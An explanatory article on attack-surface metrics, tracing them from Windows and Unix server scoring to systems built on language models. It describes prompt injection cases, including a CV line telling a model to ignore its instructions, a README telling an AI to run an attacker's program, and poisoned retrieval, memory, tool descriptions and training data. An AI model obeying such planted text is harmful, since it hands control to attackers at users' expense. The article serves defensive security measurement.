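# Measuring the attack surface of systems built on language models

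## What an attack surface metric measures

A system's attack surface is the set of parts through which an attacker can cause harm by sending data in or getting data or effects out. An attack surface metric measures those parts with one or more numbers, so that the people who build or run the system can judge how open it is to attack and how much damage an attack could do. The idea comes from work on operating systems in the early 2000s. Researchers now apply it to programs built around a large language model, which may read a user's mail, search company files, run code and make payments. These programs have the weak points of ordinary software and a new one, because text the model reads can change what the program does.

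### The parts of a system built on a language model

A large language model takes text and repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). In a model call, the surrounding software sends the model text, called the context, and gets a continuation back. On each call, the model can draw only on the context and what it learned in training. Most other parts of the system fill the context or act on the output.

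Developers usually open the context with a system prompt, which gives standing instructions about the model's role and limits. The user's request follows, and retrieval adds documents. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on these systems, describes retrieval software that converts the request into a list of numbers, finds the stored passages whose numbers are closest, and appends those passages to the context. A tool is a function, such as a web browser, a database query or a payment service, that the model can invoke by writing a call to it. The software runs the function and puts the result into the next model call. An agent is a system that repeats this cycle of planning, calling a tool and reading the result until it reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to continue. Many agents also have long-term memory, notes that the software saves in one session and loads into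 a later one, and some receive messages from other agents.

A hypothetical online shop has a support assistant that reads customers' emails, retrieves passages from the refund policy, keeps notes on each customer and can issue refunds through a payment tool. Anyone can write to the mailbox. Only staff can edit the policy, but a customer can get text into the notes by putting it in an email that the assistant summarises. The mailbox, policy store and notes are all entry points, places where content that an attacker may have written enters the system. An undeserved refund is a harmful action, an effect that the attacker wants the system to produce. The chain of steps from email to refund is an attack path, which may take weeks to complete if it runs through the notes.

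### Why text can act as an instruction

In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form meant for data such as names and addresses. The established defence is the parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's data to the database separately so that the database cannot execute the data. Language models have no equivalent defence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that they ever will. A model receives a single sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next from all of it. David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score each CV against the requirements of a job. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model has no mechanism that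 marks the recruiter's sentence as a command and the candidate's as material to assess, so it may act on either.

Security researchers call this prompt injection. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes direct from indirect injection by who the attacker is. In direct injection, the attacker is the system's main user and types the overriding instructions into the request. In indirect injection, a third party plants instructions in content that the model reads while doing a task for someone else, and the main user is often the victim. In an example from Dehghantanha, a user asks a coding assistant with web access and a command-line tool to find a trending Python project and set it up. An attacker has added a line to the project's README file with instructions for any AI to download and run a program from the attacker's site. If the software copies the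 README into the model's context without safeguards, the assistant may run the program.

NIST calls the flaw that allows prompt injection similar to the one behind SQL injection. David C considers the comparison dangerous because it suggests that the right patch will close the hole. David C's view is more useful for measurement. An inspector can record whether a program uses parameterised queries, but a model's susceptibility to injected text is a matter of degree, so testers have to estimate it as a probability. Dehghantanha advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. This is a sound design rule, but a metric that applied it would set the probability to 1 for every model and would not distinguish resistant models from easily hijacked ones.

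The direct and indirect forms also lead to different counts. The owner of a private assistant has little reason to attack it, so the owner's requests add almost nothing to its attack surface, but every incoming email adds something. Published research focuses more on the direct form. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) attributes 56.8% of the attacks it evaluated to conversational input, meaning the user's request and the system prompt. It counts 24 papers that attack through tool replies, 17 through retrieved documents and only 5 through messages between agents. These figures reflect what researchers have chosen to study, so they are not suitable as weights for a particular system.

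### Exposure, vulnerability and risk

People often use exposure, vulnerability and risk interchangeably, but a metric that mixes them up will mislead. Exposure is what an attacker can reach. A vulnerability is a flaw in what the attacker can reach. Risk is the expected loss, given how often attacks occur, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Suppose a shop uses a model that reads a public mailbox and can issue refunds. Closing the mailbox reduces exposure, though the model remains as easy to hijack. Switching to a more resistant model reduces the vulnerability while the mailbox stays open. Capping refunds at 20 dollars lowers the risk without changing the exposure or the vulnerability.

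Vulnerability is the hardest of these to pin down for a language model. Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, define it for ordinary software as the difference between two sets of behaviour, everything the system actually does minus everything its designers intended:

Vul = Beh(Actual) − Beh(Intend)

In one example, a program should reject any input string longer than 512 characters, but the programmer forgot the check, and the program runs code hidden in the long string. Only strings over that limit trigger the flaw, and adding one line of code fixes it. A language model that follows a planted instruction is doing what it was trained to do, but the instruction came from someone who should not be giving it any. No one can list every input that will have this effect, so testers can only try a sample.

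Papers on agents use the term "attack surface" in different senses. *Risky-Bench* (2026) uses it for an interface through which an adversary can influence an agent, such as its memory. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) uses it for the number of medium- and high-risk tools that the agent can see at a given step. It also adds a weighted version, because a plain count gives a tool for transferring funds the same weight as one for updating a calendar event. Measuring only the ways in or only the tools can miss a dangerous change. If the shop's assistant, which until now has read only text from staff, starts to read public email, the tool count stays the same. If an assistant that already reads public email gains a payment tool, the list of entry points may stay the same even though the possible loss is much larger. A metric therefore has to cover both what enters the system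 and what can come out of it.

### From a count of Windows features to a formula

Michael Howard, a security engineer at Microsoft, published the original count in February 2003. He listed 17 "attack vectors", features of Windows that offer likely opportunities for attack, such as open network sockets, enabled guest accounts and files that anyone can change. He weighted each instance and called the sum the Relative Attack Surface Quotient, or RASQ. An open socket scored 1.0. A background service scored 0.4, plus 0.8 if it started by default and 0.9 if it ran with administrator rights, so a service that did both scored 2.1. Howard calculated the quotient for seven versions of Windows. In the later paper, Pincus and Wing added three vectors for scripting features that Howard had left out, and the three of them put the metric into a formal model of systems and attackers.

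The results matched administrators' experience. Installing Microsoft's web server raised the score of Windows NT 4.0 steeply and that of Windows Server 2003 only slightly, and the worms Code Red and Nimda had put NT 4.0 machines running that web server at far greater risk than those without it. Applying Microsoft's own security checklists lowered the score of NT 4.0 from 598.3 to 395.4 and that of Windows 2000 from 342.2 to 305.1. Howard and colleagues took the agreement with experience as support for the method, though they thought it too early to draw conclusions about Windows Server 2003. The support is weak because it rests on anecdotes, users' experience and general reputation, and they did not check the weights against any count of attacks.

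They compared only versions of one system in the same environment, and they saw it as an advantage that the method did not require analysts to assign probabilities to attacks. They warned against reading much into the total score, since it adds different units, such as sockets and user accounts. With equal weights, a system with ten instances of one feature and none of another gets the same score as a system with the reverse, although their weaknesses are quite different. In *Measuring a System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata and Wing then replaced Howard's hand-picked list with a general definition based on a system's actions and resources.

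For a system built on a language model, the weighted count needs two more ingredients, the chance that an attack works and the size of the harm. The general form is a sum over entry points:

R = Σᵢ wᵢ × pᵢ × sᵢ

The exposure weight w measures how easily attacker-written content reaches the model through entry point i. Where this content can be counted, w is the expected number of attacker-written items the model reads in a stated period. The exploitation probability p is the chance that reading one such item leads to the harmful action. The harm severity s is the size of the loss if the action happens. An entry point that can lead to several harmful actions gets a separate term for each action.

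The same factors appear in general risk assessment. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, written in 2012 for US federal agencies, treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact. It splits likelihood into the chance that someone initiates an attack and the chance that the attack then causes harm. Under the guide, analysts estimate likelihood over a set period, such as the next six months, and can use a frequency when an attack is almost certain within that period. A busy public mailbox is almost certain to receive attacks, so a count of hostile items is a better exposure weight than a yes or no.

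### Units and scales

The product is an expected loss only if the units fit. Suppose that the shop's assistant reads 40 attacker-written emails a month, that 2% of them produce an undeserved refund, and that such a refund costs 150 dollars on average. Then

40 emails per month × 0.02 refunds per email × 150 dollars per refund = 120 dollars per month.

If the assistant also reads 5 planted notes a month and 10% of them succeed, the notes add 75 dollars, for a total of 195. Adding them this way assumes that each success costs as much as the last. That is true of refunds but not of the theft of a customer database, where a second copy does little further damage, so NIST wants analysts to establish whether a harm can occur only once or repeatedly. Several researchers have proposed replacements for the plain sum.

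If a score from 1 to 5 replaces any of these quantities, the result is no longer an amount of money, because the scores are on an ordinal scale, which gives only an order. Finishing times in a footrace are on a ratio scale. Zero seconds means no time at all, every second is the same length, and a runner who takes 40 minutes has taken twice as long as one who takes 20. Finishing places are on an ordinal scale. The runner in fourth place did not necessarily take twice as long as the runner in second, and the runners' total time cannot be calculated by adding up their places.

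Severity ratings usually rank attacks without measuring how much worse one is than another, so the numbers assigned to them can change which system scores worse. For example, system X might suffer 0.4 successful high-severity attacks a month, and system Y 0.5 medium-severity ones. If medium scores 2 and high scores 3, X comes out worse, at 1.2 against 1.0. If medium scores 5 and high scores 6, the ranking of severities is the same, but Y comes out worse, at 2.5 against 2.4. Howard's quotient has a related problem. The checklists lowered the score of Windows 2000 by about 11%, but machines that had followed them escaped the Code Red worm entirely, so the percentage didn't show how much the risk from that worm had changed.

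NIST's guide makes much the same distinction between ordinal and ratio scales, without using those terms. In a quantitative assessment, as NIST defines it, the proportions between numbers keep their meaning outside the assessment, but they do not in a semi-quantitative one, which uses bins or scores from 1 to 10. NIST still considers bins useful because they translate easily into words that decision makers understand, such as "very high", and because bins that are fine enough help rank risks better than purely verbal categories do.

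### Decisions the number can serve

Comparing two versions of a system is the least demanding use of an attack surface metric. If the new version is no worse at any entry point and better at one, it has the smaller attack surface under any positive weights, so an ordinal scale is enough. The weights matter when a release closes one entry point and opens another. In either case, both systems must face the same attackers in the same setting, which is why Howard and colleagues warned against ranking Windows and Linux by their attack surface quotients.

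Ranks are not enough for choosing a defence, because the buyer has to compare the reduction in risk with the price. For the shop, a filter that halves the success rate of hostile emails saves 60 dollars a month, so it is a poor purchase at 100 dollars a month. The saving may be less than 60 dollars, because attackers who find email blocked may put more effort into the notes, which NIST calls threat shifting. The analyst should therefore recalculate the total with the filter in place, including any change in exposure elsewhere.

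The most demanding use is gating a release, where the operator refuses to deploy a system whose expected loss exceeds a set limit. NIST lists authorising or refusing operation among the decisions that risk assessments support. This use requires an accurate estimate of the loss itself. If the shop has underestimated every exposure weight by a factor of ten, it will still rank two versions correctly, but a system with an expected loss of 1,950 dollars a month will pass a limit of 500. A new tool, model or attack technique can also invalidate the estimate, and the operator then has to measure again before relying on the gate.

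## The original method for ordinary software

Howard's list of features came from the history of attacks on Windows, so scoring a mail server his way required an expert to draw up another list. Under Manadhata and Wing's method, an analyst instead finds every place where data crosses the program's boundary, weights each place by the damage an attacker could do there and the effort needed to gain access, and adds up the weights. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System’s Attack Surface*, tried this on two mail servers and two file servers, then tested how much the results depended on their own choices.

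### Finding the ways in and out

The method covers functions in the code (which the authors call methods), communication channels and stored data. A function that receives data from outside the program is an entry point, and one that sends data out is an exit point. The term "entry point" is broader for language model systems, where it can refer to a whole mailbox. A direct entry point gets its data from a user, another program or a stored file, while an indirect one gets it through another function inside the program. In a web server, the function that accepts a login name is a direct entry point, and the authentication function it passes the name to is an indirect one.

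Channels are the connections, such as network sockets, through which an attacker reaches the program. Untrusted data items are files, cookies, database records and other stored data that both the program and an attacker can use. An attacker can put data in one of these for the program to read days later.

To find the functions, Manadhata and colleagues listed the C library calls that bring data into a program or send it out. Any function containing one of these calls counted as a direct entry or exit point. They marked the lines where the process changes its privileges and where users log in, then used the call graph to sort the functions by privilege and access rights. A function that could run at two privilege levels counted twice. To find the channels and files, they ran each server with its default settings and observed which ones it opened.

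These procedures miss some of the attack surface. The team found no tool that could trace data from function to function, so they identified only some of the indirect entry points in the mail servers and none in the file servers. Watching a running program can also miss a channel that the program opens only in unusual circumstances.

### The damage potential-effort ratio

The weight of each resource is a ratio:

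damage potential-effort ratio = damage potential / effort

Damage potential is the harm an attacker can do by using a resource. For functions, it depends on the privilege level, because an attacker who takes over a function gains its privileges. For channels, it depends on the protocol, and for stored data, it depends on the type of item. Effort is the work of acquiring the access rights needed to use the resource.

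The analyst ranks the levels and then gives them numbers. Root, the Unix account with full control, scores 5 for privilege, and an ordinary authenticated user scores 3. For effort, access without a login scores 1 and access with a login scores 3. A function that runs as root gets 5/1 = 5 if anyone can reach it, and 5/3, or about 1.67, if only logged-in users can. The authors intend the numbers to be proportional, so a privilege level that allows three times the damage should get three times the number. Dividing and adding the numbers makes sense only if this holds. The authors assigned them from their own knowledge of Unix and the servers.

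The result is three sums, one each for the set of functions M, the set of channels C and the set of data items I:

(Σ ratio(m) for m in M, Σ ratio(c) for c in C, Σ ratio(d) for d in I)

Keeping the sums separate avoids Howard's problem of adding sockets to user accounts, but one program may then score higher than another on one sum and lower on a different sum.

In the general form R = Σᵢ wᵢ × pᵢ × sᵢ, damage potential corresponds to the harm severity s, and the inverse of effort corresponds to the exposure weight w. Manadhata and colleagues deliberately left out the exploitation probability p because they wanted a measure that would also cover flaws nobody had found yet. A high score therefore means that an attacker could exploit whatever flaws exist with less effort and do more damage, not that the program has many flaws.

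### Two mail servers

The mail servers were Courier-IMAP 4.0.1 and Cyrus 2.2.10, each with about 33,000 to 34,000 lines of relevant code. All of Cyrus's functions run under a special account, cyrus, that can read every user's mail. Its assigned privilege score is 4, between the scores for root and an ordinary user. The table shows how to calculate the sum for functions from their counts.

| Server | Privilege | Access rights | Entry and exit points | Ratio | Contribution |
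|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | root (5) | no login (1) | 56 | 5/1 | 280.00 |
| Courier | root (5) | logged in (3) | 31 | 5/3 | 51.67 |
| Courier | ordinary user (3) | logged in (3) | 142 | 3/3 | 142.00 |
| Cyrus | cyrus (4) | no login (1) | 40 | 4/1 | 160.00 |
| Cyrus | cyrus (4) | anonymous (1) | 35 | 4/1 | 140.00 |
| Cyrus | cyrus (4) | logged in (3) | 35 | 4/3 | 46.67 |
| Cyrus | cyrus (4) | administrator (4) | 37 | 4/4 | 37.00 |

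The contributions add up to 473.67 for Courier and 383.67 for Cyrus. Manadhata and colleagues print the full results as (522.00, 2.25, 72.13) for Courier and (383.60, 3.25, 66.50) for Cyrus. The difference for Cyrus is only rounding, but 522.00 is wrong for the counts and weights they give. The expression they print beside it is correct: 56 × 5/1 + 31 × 5/3 + 142 × 3/3. Courier still has the larger sum after the correction, but its lead is 23% instead of 36%.

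The other two sums are correct. Both servers open two network channels for mail and one local channel. Cyrus scores one point more for channels because it opens another network channel for editing mail filters. Courier scores higher for stored data, mainly because it uses more files with the lowest access requirement, 53 against 50. Each file counts once for reading and once for writing.

Cyrus thus has the smaller attack surface for functions and data, and Courier has the smaller one for channels. The authors leave the choice to the administrator, who would choose Cyrus if most worried about attackers gaining higher privileges, or Courier if most worried about open channels.

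Even the sum for functions includes functions that are not open to every attacker. Someone without an account can use only those that require no login or allow anonymous access. These contribute 300 for Cyrus and 280 for Courier, so Cyrus is slightly worse against that attacker. Courier's higher total comes from functions that only logged-in users can reach. The method requires no assumptions about the attacker, which makes it easy to apply but hides this reversal.

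### How the chosen numbers change the order

The two file servers, ProFTPD 1.2.10 and Wu-FTPD 2.6.2, each open one channel and have similar sums for stored data, so the comparison depends on their functions. Manadhata and colleagues report function sums of 312.99 for ProFTPD and 392.33 for Wu-FTPD. Recalculating from their counts gives 322.00 for ProFTPD, which again leaves the order unchanged.

They then kept the ranking of the levels fixed and varied the step between one level and the next from 1 to 20. The lowest privilege level stayed at 3 and the lowest access level at 1. With a privilege step of 2, for example, the three privilege levels score 3, 5 and 7.

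| Privilege step | Access step | ProFTPD | Wu-FTPD | Larger attack surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 349.7 | 444.6 | Wu-FTPD |
| 17 | 6 | 1785.3 | 1672.1 | ProFTPD |

The order reverses although neither server has changed and both sets of numbers follow the same ranking. Wu-FTPD has more functions that run as root and need no login. ProFTPD runs many of its functions under a special account with a middle privilege level, while the corresponding Wu-FTPD functions run at the lowest level, whose value stays at 3. As the step between privilege levels grows, those middle-level functions raise ProFTPD's score above Wu-FTPD's.

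With a privilege step of 1 or 2, Wu-FTPD always has the larger score, and with a step of 15 or more, ProFTPD always does. Between those values, the result depends on the access step. The authors recommend a privilege step from this middle range so that both attributes can affect the result. That is reasonable for a formula with two attributes, but the result is also most sensitive to arbitrary numbers in this range. At a privilege step of 8, their counts give ProFTPD the larger score with an access step of 5 (957 against 948) and Wu-FTPD the larger score with an access step of 6 (942 against 939). A reader given only one of these results would learn little beyond which step the analyst chose.

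The mail server comparison was less sensitive. Courier had the larger score for almost every combination of steps, so a reader can trust that ordering more. Repeating a comparison over a range of plausible weights takes little effort and shows which results depend on the programs and which depend on the analyst's choice of weights.

### The survey and the security bulletins

The method assumes that functions, channels and data are the right things to count, that the ratio indicates how likely attackers are to use a resource, and that attributes such as privilege and access rights indicate damage and effort. Manadhata and colleagues surveyed twenty experienced Linux administrators by email about all of these assumptions. Fifteen worked at universities, four at companies and one at a government agency. The administrators rated their agreement on a five-point scale and explained their answers.

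Nineteen of the twenty agreed with counting functions, nineteen with counting channels and seventeen with counting data. Fourteen supported the ratio and four opposed it. Most also accepted privilege as a sign of damage and access rights as a sign of effort. They were split over whether a channel's protocol or a data item's type indicates damage, and several objected that the damage depends on the function that processes the data. The printed table for data type shows nine in favour, one against and ten neutral, but according to the text, most disagreed. The reported p-value of 0.83 fits the text, because nine votes in favour and one against would have moved the average clearly away from neutral. The neutral and negative columns were probably swapped.

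A survey like this measures whether people in the field find the method sensible. Administrators who share a mistaken belief about attacks would endorse a metric based on that belief.

The second test used 110 Microsoft security bulletins from January 2004 to February 2006, which described flaws and rated their severity. Since many bulletins covered several flaws or several versions of Windows, they yielded 202 observations. All 202 mentioned a function, 170 a channel and 108 a data item. In a regression of severity rating on the attributes, each extra point of privilege multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 2.6, and each extra point of required access rights cut them by about 44%. Both effects were statistically significant and in the direction the method predicts.

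The evidence is weaker than it looks. Microsoft rated flaws by their impact and how hard they were to exploit, which is close to what privilege and access rights measure, so the regression mostly shows that the metric agrees with Microsoft's ratings. The data also cover only flaws that someone had already found, so they cannot show whether functions with high ratios are more likely to contain flaws or suffer attacks than functions with low ones. The only systematic evidence for the assumption that the ratio predicts attacks comes from the fourteen administrators who agreed with it.

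The authors acknowledge that they had not validated any particular score and planned to compare scores with real attacks later. They offer anecdotes instead. For example, the Sasser worm entered Windows 2000 and Windows XP through an interface open to everyone, but it did not affect Windows Server 2003, where Microsoft had restricted that interface to local administrators. This supports counting access rights as effort, but it gives no reason to prefer an effort score of 3 over one of 18.

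### Later tests against known vulnerabilities

The best later evidence concerns which code belongs to the attack surface. In *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces*, Theisen, Herzig and colleagues (2015) used crash reports from Windows 8 to identify this code. A stack trace lists the functions that were active when a program crashed, so it captures the indirect entry points that Manadhata's team could not trace. The researchers counted a binary (a compiled program file) as part of the attack surface if it appeared in the trace of any crash not caused by hardware.

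This rule selected 48.4% of the binaries, which contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities. On average, a binary on the attack surface had about 19 times as many known vulnerabilities as one off it. Some of the difference may arise because heavily used code crashes more often and testers probably examine it more closely. Theisen and colleagues also warn that they studied one system and had no complete map of its attack surface to check against.

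They then trained statistical models to predict which source files were vulnerable. Restricting the models to files on the attack surface raised precision, the share of flagged files that were vulnerable, from 0.5 to 0.69. Recall, the share of vulnerable files that the models found, rose from 0.02 to 0.05, so the models still missed about 95% of them. Knowing the attack surface helped testers decide where to look but did not let them predict where the flaws were. The study also treats each file as either on the attack surface or off it, so it provides no evidence for the damage potential-effort ratio or the three sums.

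Other researchers combined the idea with information about particular flaws. Younis, Malaiya and Ray examined 25 vulnerabilities in the Apache web server and 86 in the Linux kernel, checking whether an attacker could reach the flawed code from an entry point and whether that code involved dangerous system calls. Their results can differ from Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores, which rate individual software flaws from 0 to 10, but a disagreement doesn't show which rating is better. A project described in CPS-VO's *Attack Surface and Defense-in-Depth Metrics* (2015) used random walks, and its metric improved when developers fixed a vulnerability and worsened when they introduced one. Manadhata and Wing's sums would stay the same in both cases unless the change also affected privileges, access rights or the number of resources.

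Nayak, Marino and colleagues (2014) argue in *Some vulnerabilities are different than others* that vulnerability counts, severity and attack surface give an incomplete picture of security, partly because attackers never exploit some vulnerabilities. USENIX's *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018) puts the share they exploit at about 15%. Attacks are also concentrated on a few flaws. Among 20 that attackers exploited before a fix existed, two accounted for millions of attacks and most of the others for a few dozen.

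The cost of a working exploit may be part of the reason. Dumitraș (2014), one of Nayak's co-authors, reports that the developer of a criminal hacking kit advertised a budget of 100,000 dollars in 2013 to buy exploits for flaws that had no fix. The damage potential-effort ratio leaves out this cost because it measures effort only by access rights.

### When every function has the same privilege

Even in ordinary software, privilege does not always distinguish one function from another. In *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Enterprise Software*, Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing applied the method to three versions of a component of SAP's NetWeaver business platform. All of the platform's code runs with one privilege level, so they weighted functions by the source of their data instead. SAP's own security review had rated possible attacks, and the average rating was 1 for attacks through other systems,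 3 for attacks through stored data and 5 for attacks through input parameters. The researchers converted these ratings to weights of 1, 18 and 35 by adding 8.5 for each rating point above 1. They took 8.5 from the middle of the range that the file server test had suggested.

A public function with two input parameters and three calls to other systems has a damage potential of 2 × 35 + 3 × 1 = 73. With an effort score of 1, its ratio of damage potential to effort is 73. If only other parts of the platform can call it, the effort score is 18 and the ratio falls to about 4. The totals for the three versions rose from 4,649 to 4,687 and then to 5,298 because of new features. In the third version, SAP's developers had made one public interface internal, which limited the increase. The tool is useful for spotting such changes between versions, but the weights of 18 and 35 come from a rule for spacing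 numbers, not from a finding by SAP's reviewers that attacks through input parameters are 35 times as harmful as attacks through other systems.

The same problem is more severe for a language model with tools. On a Unix server, privilege belongs to a function. A server can read its configuration as root, then switch to an ordinary account before it handles requests, so an attacker who takes over a later function gets only the lower privilege. But a model can turn any text it reads into a call to any tool it has, no matter who wrote the text.

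The damage potential then depends on the tools available to the model and no longer on the entry point. Suppose the shop's assistant reads a public mailbox, with an effort score of 1, and a staff-only policy store, with an effort score of 3. If it can only send replies, with a damage potential of 1, the total is 1/1 + 1/3, or about 1.33. A refund tool with a damage potential of 5 raises the total to 5/1 + 5/3, or about 6.67, although the entry points have not changed. The mailbox still contributes three times as much as the policy store, so damage potential no longer helps the analyst decide which to secure first.

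A map of function calls is also less useful for systems built on language models. It shows that every input can reach every tool through the model's output, but not how likely a given email is to trigger a refund. Counting functions can mislead too, because a single function may load web pages, emails and files into the context.

The search for data that crosses the system's boundary carries over much better. Attackers may be able to write to retrieved documents and long-term memory, which are stored data, and tools let data leave the system. Access rights still help estimate the attacker's effort, provided that the analyst traces the text back to its source. For example, if only the assistant could write to its notes on customers, they would look safe under the original scheme, but an attacker would need only the ability to send an email to plant text there.

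Developers can restore some of the old separation by deciding in ordinary code which tools the model may use at each step. If the shop's software disables the refund tool whenever the context contains text from a customer, an email can no longer trigger a refund directly, so the mailbox has a lower damage potential than a staff-only source. The restriction must also cover the notes, or an instruction saved there from an email could reach the refund tool in a later session.

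## Listing the entry points

Disabling the refund tool whenever the context contains customer text works only if the developers know every way customer text can enter the context. An inventory of entry points records those ways. It also determines which terms appear in the sum R = Σᵢ wᵢ × pᵢ × sᵢ, so an entry point the analyst overlooks adds nothing to R, however dangerous it is.

### Tracing text back to its writer

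The analyst works backwards from the model's input. Before each model call, the agent's software converts the whole conversation into a single sequence of tokens, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes. The analyst logs this sequence, splits it into the strings the software joined together, and traces each string through the code to the people who could have written it. For each string, the inventory records who can write it, when the model receives it, and which tools the model can call while it is in the context.

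An analyst can't reliably tell who wrote a string from its position in the context. *A Survey on Agentic Security* describes orchestrators, programs that coordinate an agent's work, which paraphrase the user's request and put the result in the system prompt. Text based on the user's request then appears where the developer's instructions normally go. To avoid attributing a string to the wrong person, the analyst can check it against the five classes of attacker that Dehghantanha and co-author Sajad Homayoun distinguish: outsiders who talk to the system, people who provide content it reads, suppliers of its components, insiders, and anyone who takes over a connected service.

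The list of tools for each entry point must include those that become available later, because text stays in the context after the model first reads it. Suppose the shop's software withholds the refund tool until the assistant has looked up the order. The email arrives earlier but is still in the context when the refund tool becomes available, so the inventory must list that tool against the email. Recording only the dangerous tools keeps the list short. *MemLineage* (2026), which proposes a defence for agent memory, singles out tools that write files, transfer money, send web requests or run code.

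An inventory for the shop might begin as follows, assuming the payment tool's replies include a reference line that the customer typed. Each of these strings is in the context at some point when the refund tool is available.

| Entry point | Who can write to it | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer email | Anyone | When the email arrives |
| Refund policy | Staff | When the search selects a passage |
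| Notes on customers | Anyone, through emails that the assistant summarises | In later sessions with the same customer |
| Payment tool's replies | The payment company and, in the reference line, the customer | After each call to the tool |
| Tool descriptions | The developers of each tool | At the start of every session |

### Eight types and their difficulties

User prompts can contain text the user didn't write. When a user pastes a supplier's contract into a request, for example, the supplier has written part of the prompt. The system prompt may not come entirely from the developer either. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, notes that organisations share prompt templates, so an attacker who alters a shared template can put hidden instructions into every agent that uses it.

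The share of a document collection that outsiders can write is a poor measure of how much of their text the model reads, because retrieval software selects passages for relevance and attackers can write theirs to match the questions they expect. In the PoisonedRAG attack, which Chu describes, five planted documents in a collection of more than 10,000 were usually enough to corrupt the answers the attacker had targeted. The inventory should therefore record both who can add documents and how often the search returns passages written by outsiders.

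An agent chooses many of the web pages and files it reads while it works, so the analyst has to list classes of them, such as any page that a search engine returns, instead of individual pages. If the agent looks at screens, the inventory must include images as well as text, because an image can carry an attack without containing any text for a filter to inspect. *A Survey on Agentic Security* reports attacks that alter a web page's pixels imperceptibly, and one that hides its payload in a desktop wallpaper, which the agent captures in a screenshot during an unrelated task.

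A single tool reply can mix text from several writers. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) includes issues, package metadata and automated build logs among the sources that an attacker may write. A reply from a code-hosting service comes from a reputable company but may contain an issue that a stranger posted. The analyst should therefore trace each field of the reply separately, as with the reference line in the shop's payment tool.

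A model learns which tools it can call from their names and descriptions. Many agents get these from servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. The agent loads the descriptions before the user's first message, so an instruction planted in one can work even if the model never calls that tool. Chu reports that Hou and colleagues found planted instructions in the tool descriptions of 5% of the open-source MCP servers they analysed. This figure is preliminary and comes from a preprint that had not yet been reviewed. How often the model reads a description depends on the number of sessions, not on how often the agent uses the tool.

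It can be hard to see who supplied the contents of long-term memory. In the system that *MemLineage* models, either the surrounding software or the agent writes each entry, so a careless inventory would name the assistant as the only writer. An attacker may not need direct access to the store. *A Survey on Agentic Security* describes an attack called MINJA, which uses ordinary queries to make an agent save malicious records that another user's session later retrieves. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) explains that a model cannot reliably tell which source a piece of content came from once several sources share a context. The software therefore has to record a note's origin when it saves the note. If the context held text from several writers at that point, the cautious choice is to assign the note to the least trusted of them.

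Messages from other agents need the same treatment. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* treats text as attacker-writable again whenever it re-enters a component that can take actions. Suppose the shop adds a billing agent that reads only messages from the support assistant. The support assistant reads public email, so anyone may be able to get text to the billing agent. Cryptographic signatures can prove which agent sent a message but not where its content came from, and a hijacked agent can pass on an attack through its normal channel.

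The supply chain of models and plugins is the hardest to trace, because an attack there may never appear as a string in the context. Someone who tampers with a model's training data can install a backdoor in its weights, a hidden behaviour that only a certain trigger activates. A plugin's own code can also do harm. Chu reports that a compromised MCP server for the email service Postmark added a hidden recipient to outgoing messages, sending their contents to an attacker for an extended period. Chu classes this as an attack through tool descriptions, but a plugin that handles outgoing mail could do the same without the model reading any planted text. Besides strings, the inventory should therefore list each model, package and plugin, with its supplier and how its updates arrive.

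### Published lists compared

Researchers have divided this territory in several ways. The table shows roughly where three published lists put each of the eight types.

| Type | Dehghantanha and Homayoun | *A Survey on Agentic Security* | Chu |
|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts | Prompt/content | Conversational input | Foundation or tool execution |
| Retrieved documents | Indexing and retrieval, separately | Retrieved document | Memory |
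| Web pages and files | Prompt/content | Environment observation | Tool execution |
| Tool replies | Prompt/content | Tool response | Tool execution |
| Tool names and descriptions | No separate entry | Tool response | Ecosystem |
| Long-term memory | State/memory | Persistent memory | Memory |
| Messages from other agents | Multi-agent | Inter-agent communication | Coordination |
| Models and plugins | Supply chain | Mostly left out | Foundation or ecosystem |

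Dehghantanha and Homayoun list eight vectors. The two missing from the table, tools and cloud services, are mainly places where an attack takes effect. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that prompt injection often comes first. An analyst who gave every vector its own term would count an email that triggers a refund twice, under prompts and under tools. Their table is more useful for its column on persistence, which shows whether an attack lasts for one session or persists in an index, a memory store or an update channel.

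Chu sorts attacks into seven layers, each crossed with four classes of delay. The table leaves out the cognitive layer, which covers the agent's reasoning and planning, and the governance layer, which covers logging and accountability, because outside text does not enter at either. Chu's layers cannot replace an inventory of entry points, but they do what Chu designed them to do, which is show where a defence belongs. For example, a filter that checks only the user's message would miss text injected through a tool's reply.

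The eight entry points in *A Survey on Agentic Security* come closest to what a metric needs. The survey seems to reach eight by counting the user's query and the system prompt separately. One of the eight, reflection output, is the agent's own reasoning, which the software feeds back to it as input. A metric doesn't need a separate term for reflection output within a session, because any attack in it must have come from something the agent had already read.

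Kong, Lin and colleagues (2025) use a coarser scheme in *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication*, sorting communication by whether the agent is dealing with a user, another agent or its environment. This works for organising a review of protocols, but it puts a staff-only database and the open web in the same category.

### Why counts of papers do not measure danger

The surveys also count how many papers study each kind of attack, but these counts may be poor weights for measuring an attack surface. *A Survey on Agentic Security* assigns 74 papers to entry points, and one paper can count under several. Conversational input has by far the most papers, environment observations have 20, few papers study messages between agents, and none attack reflection output. The survey suggests that convenience explains much of conversational input's lead, since a researcher can test a chat prompt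 without building tools, a memory store or a second agent.

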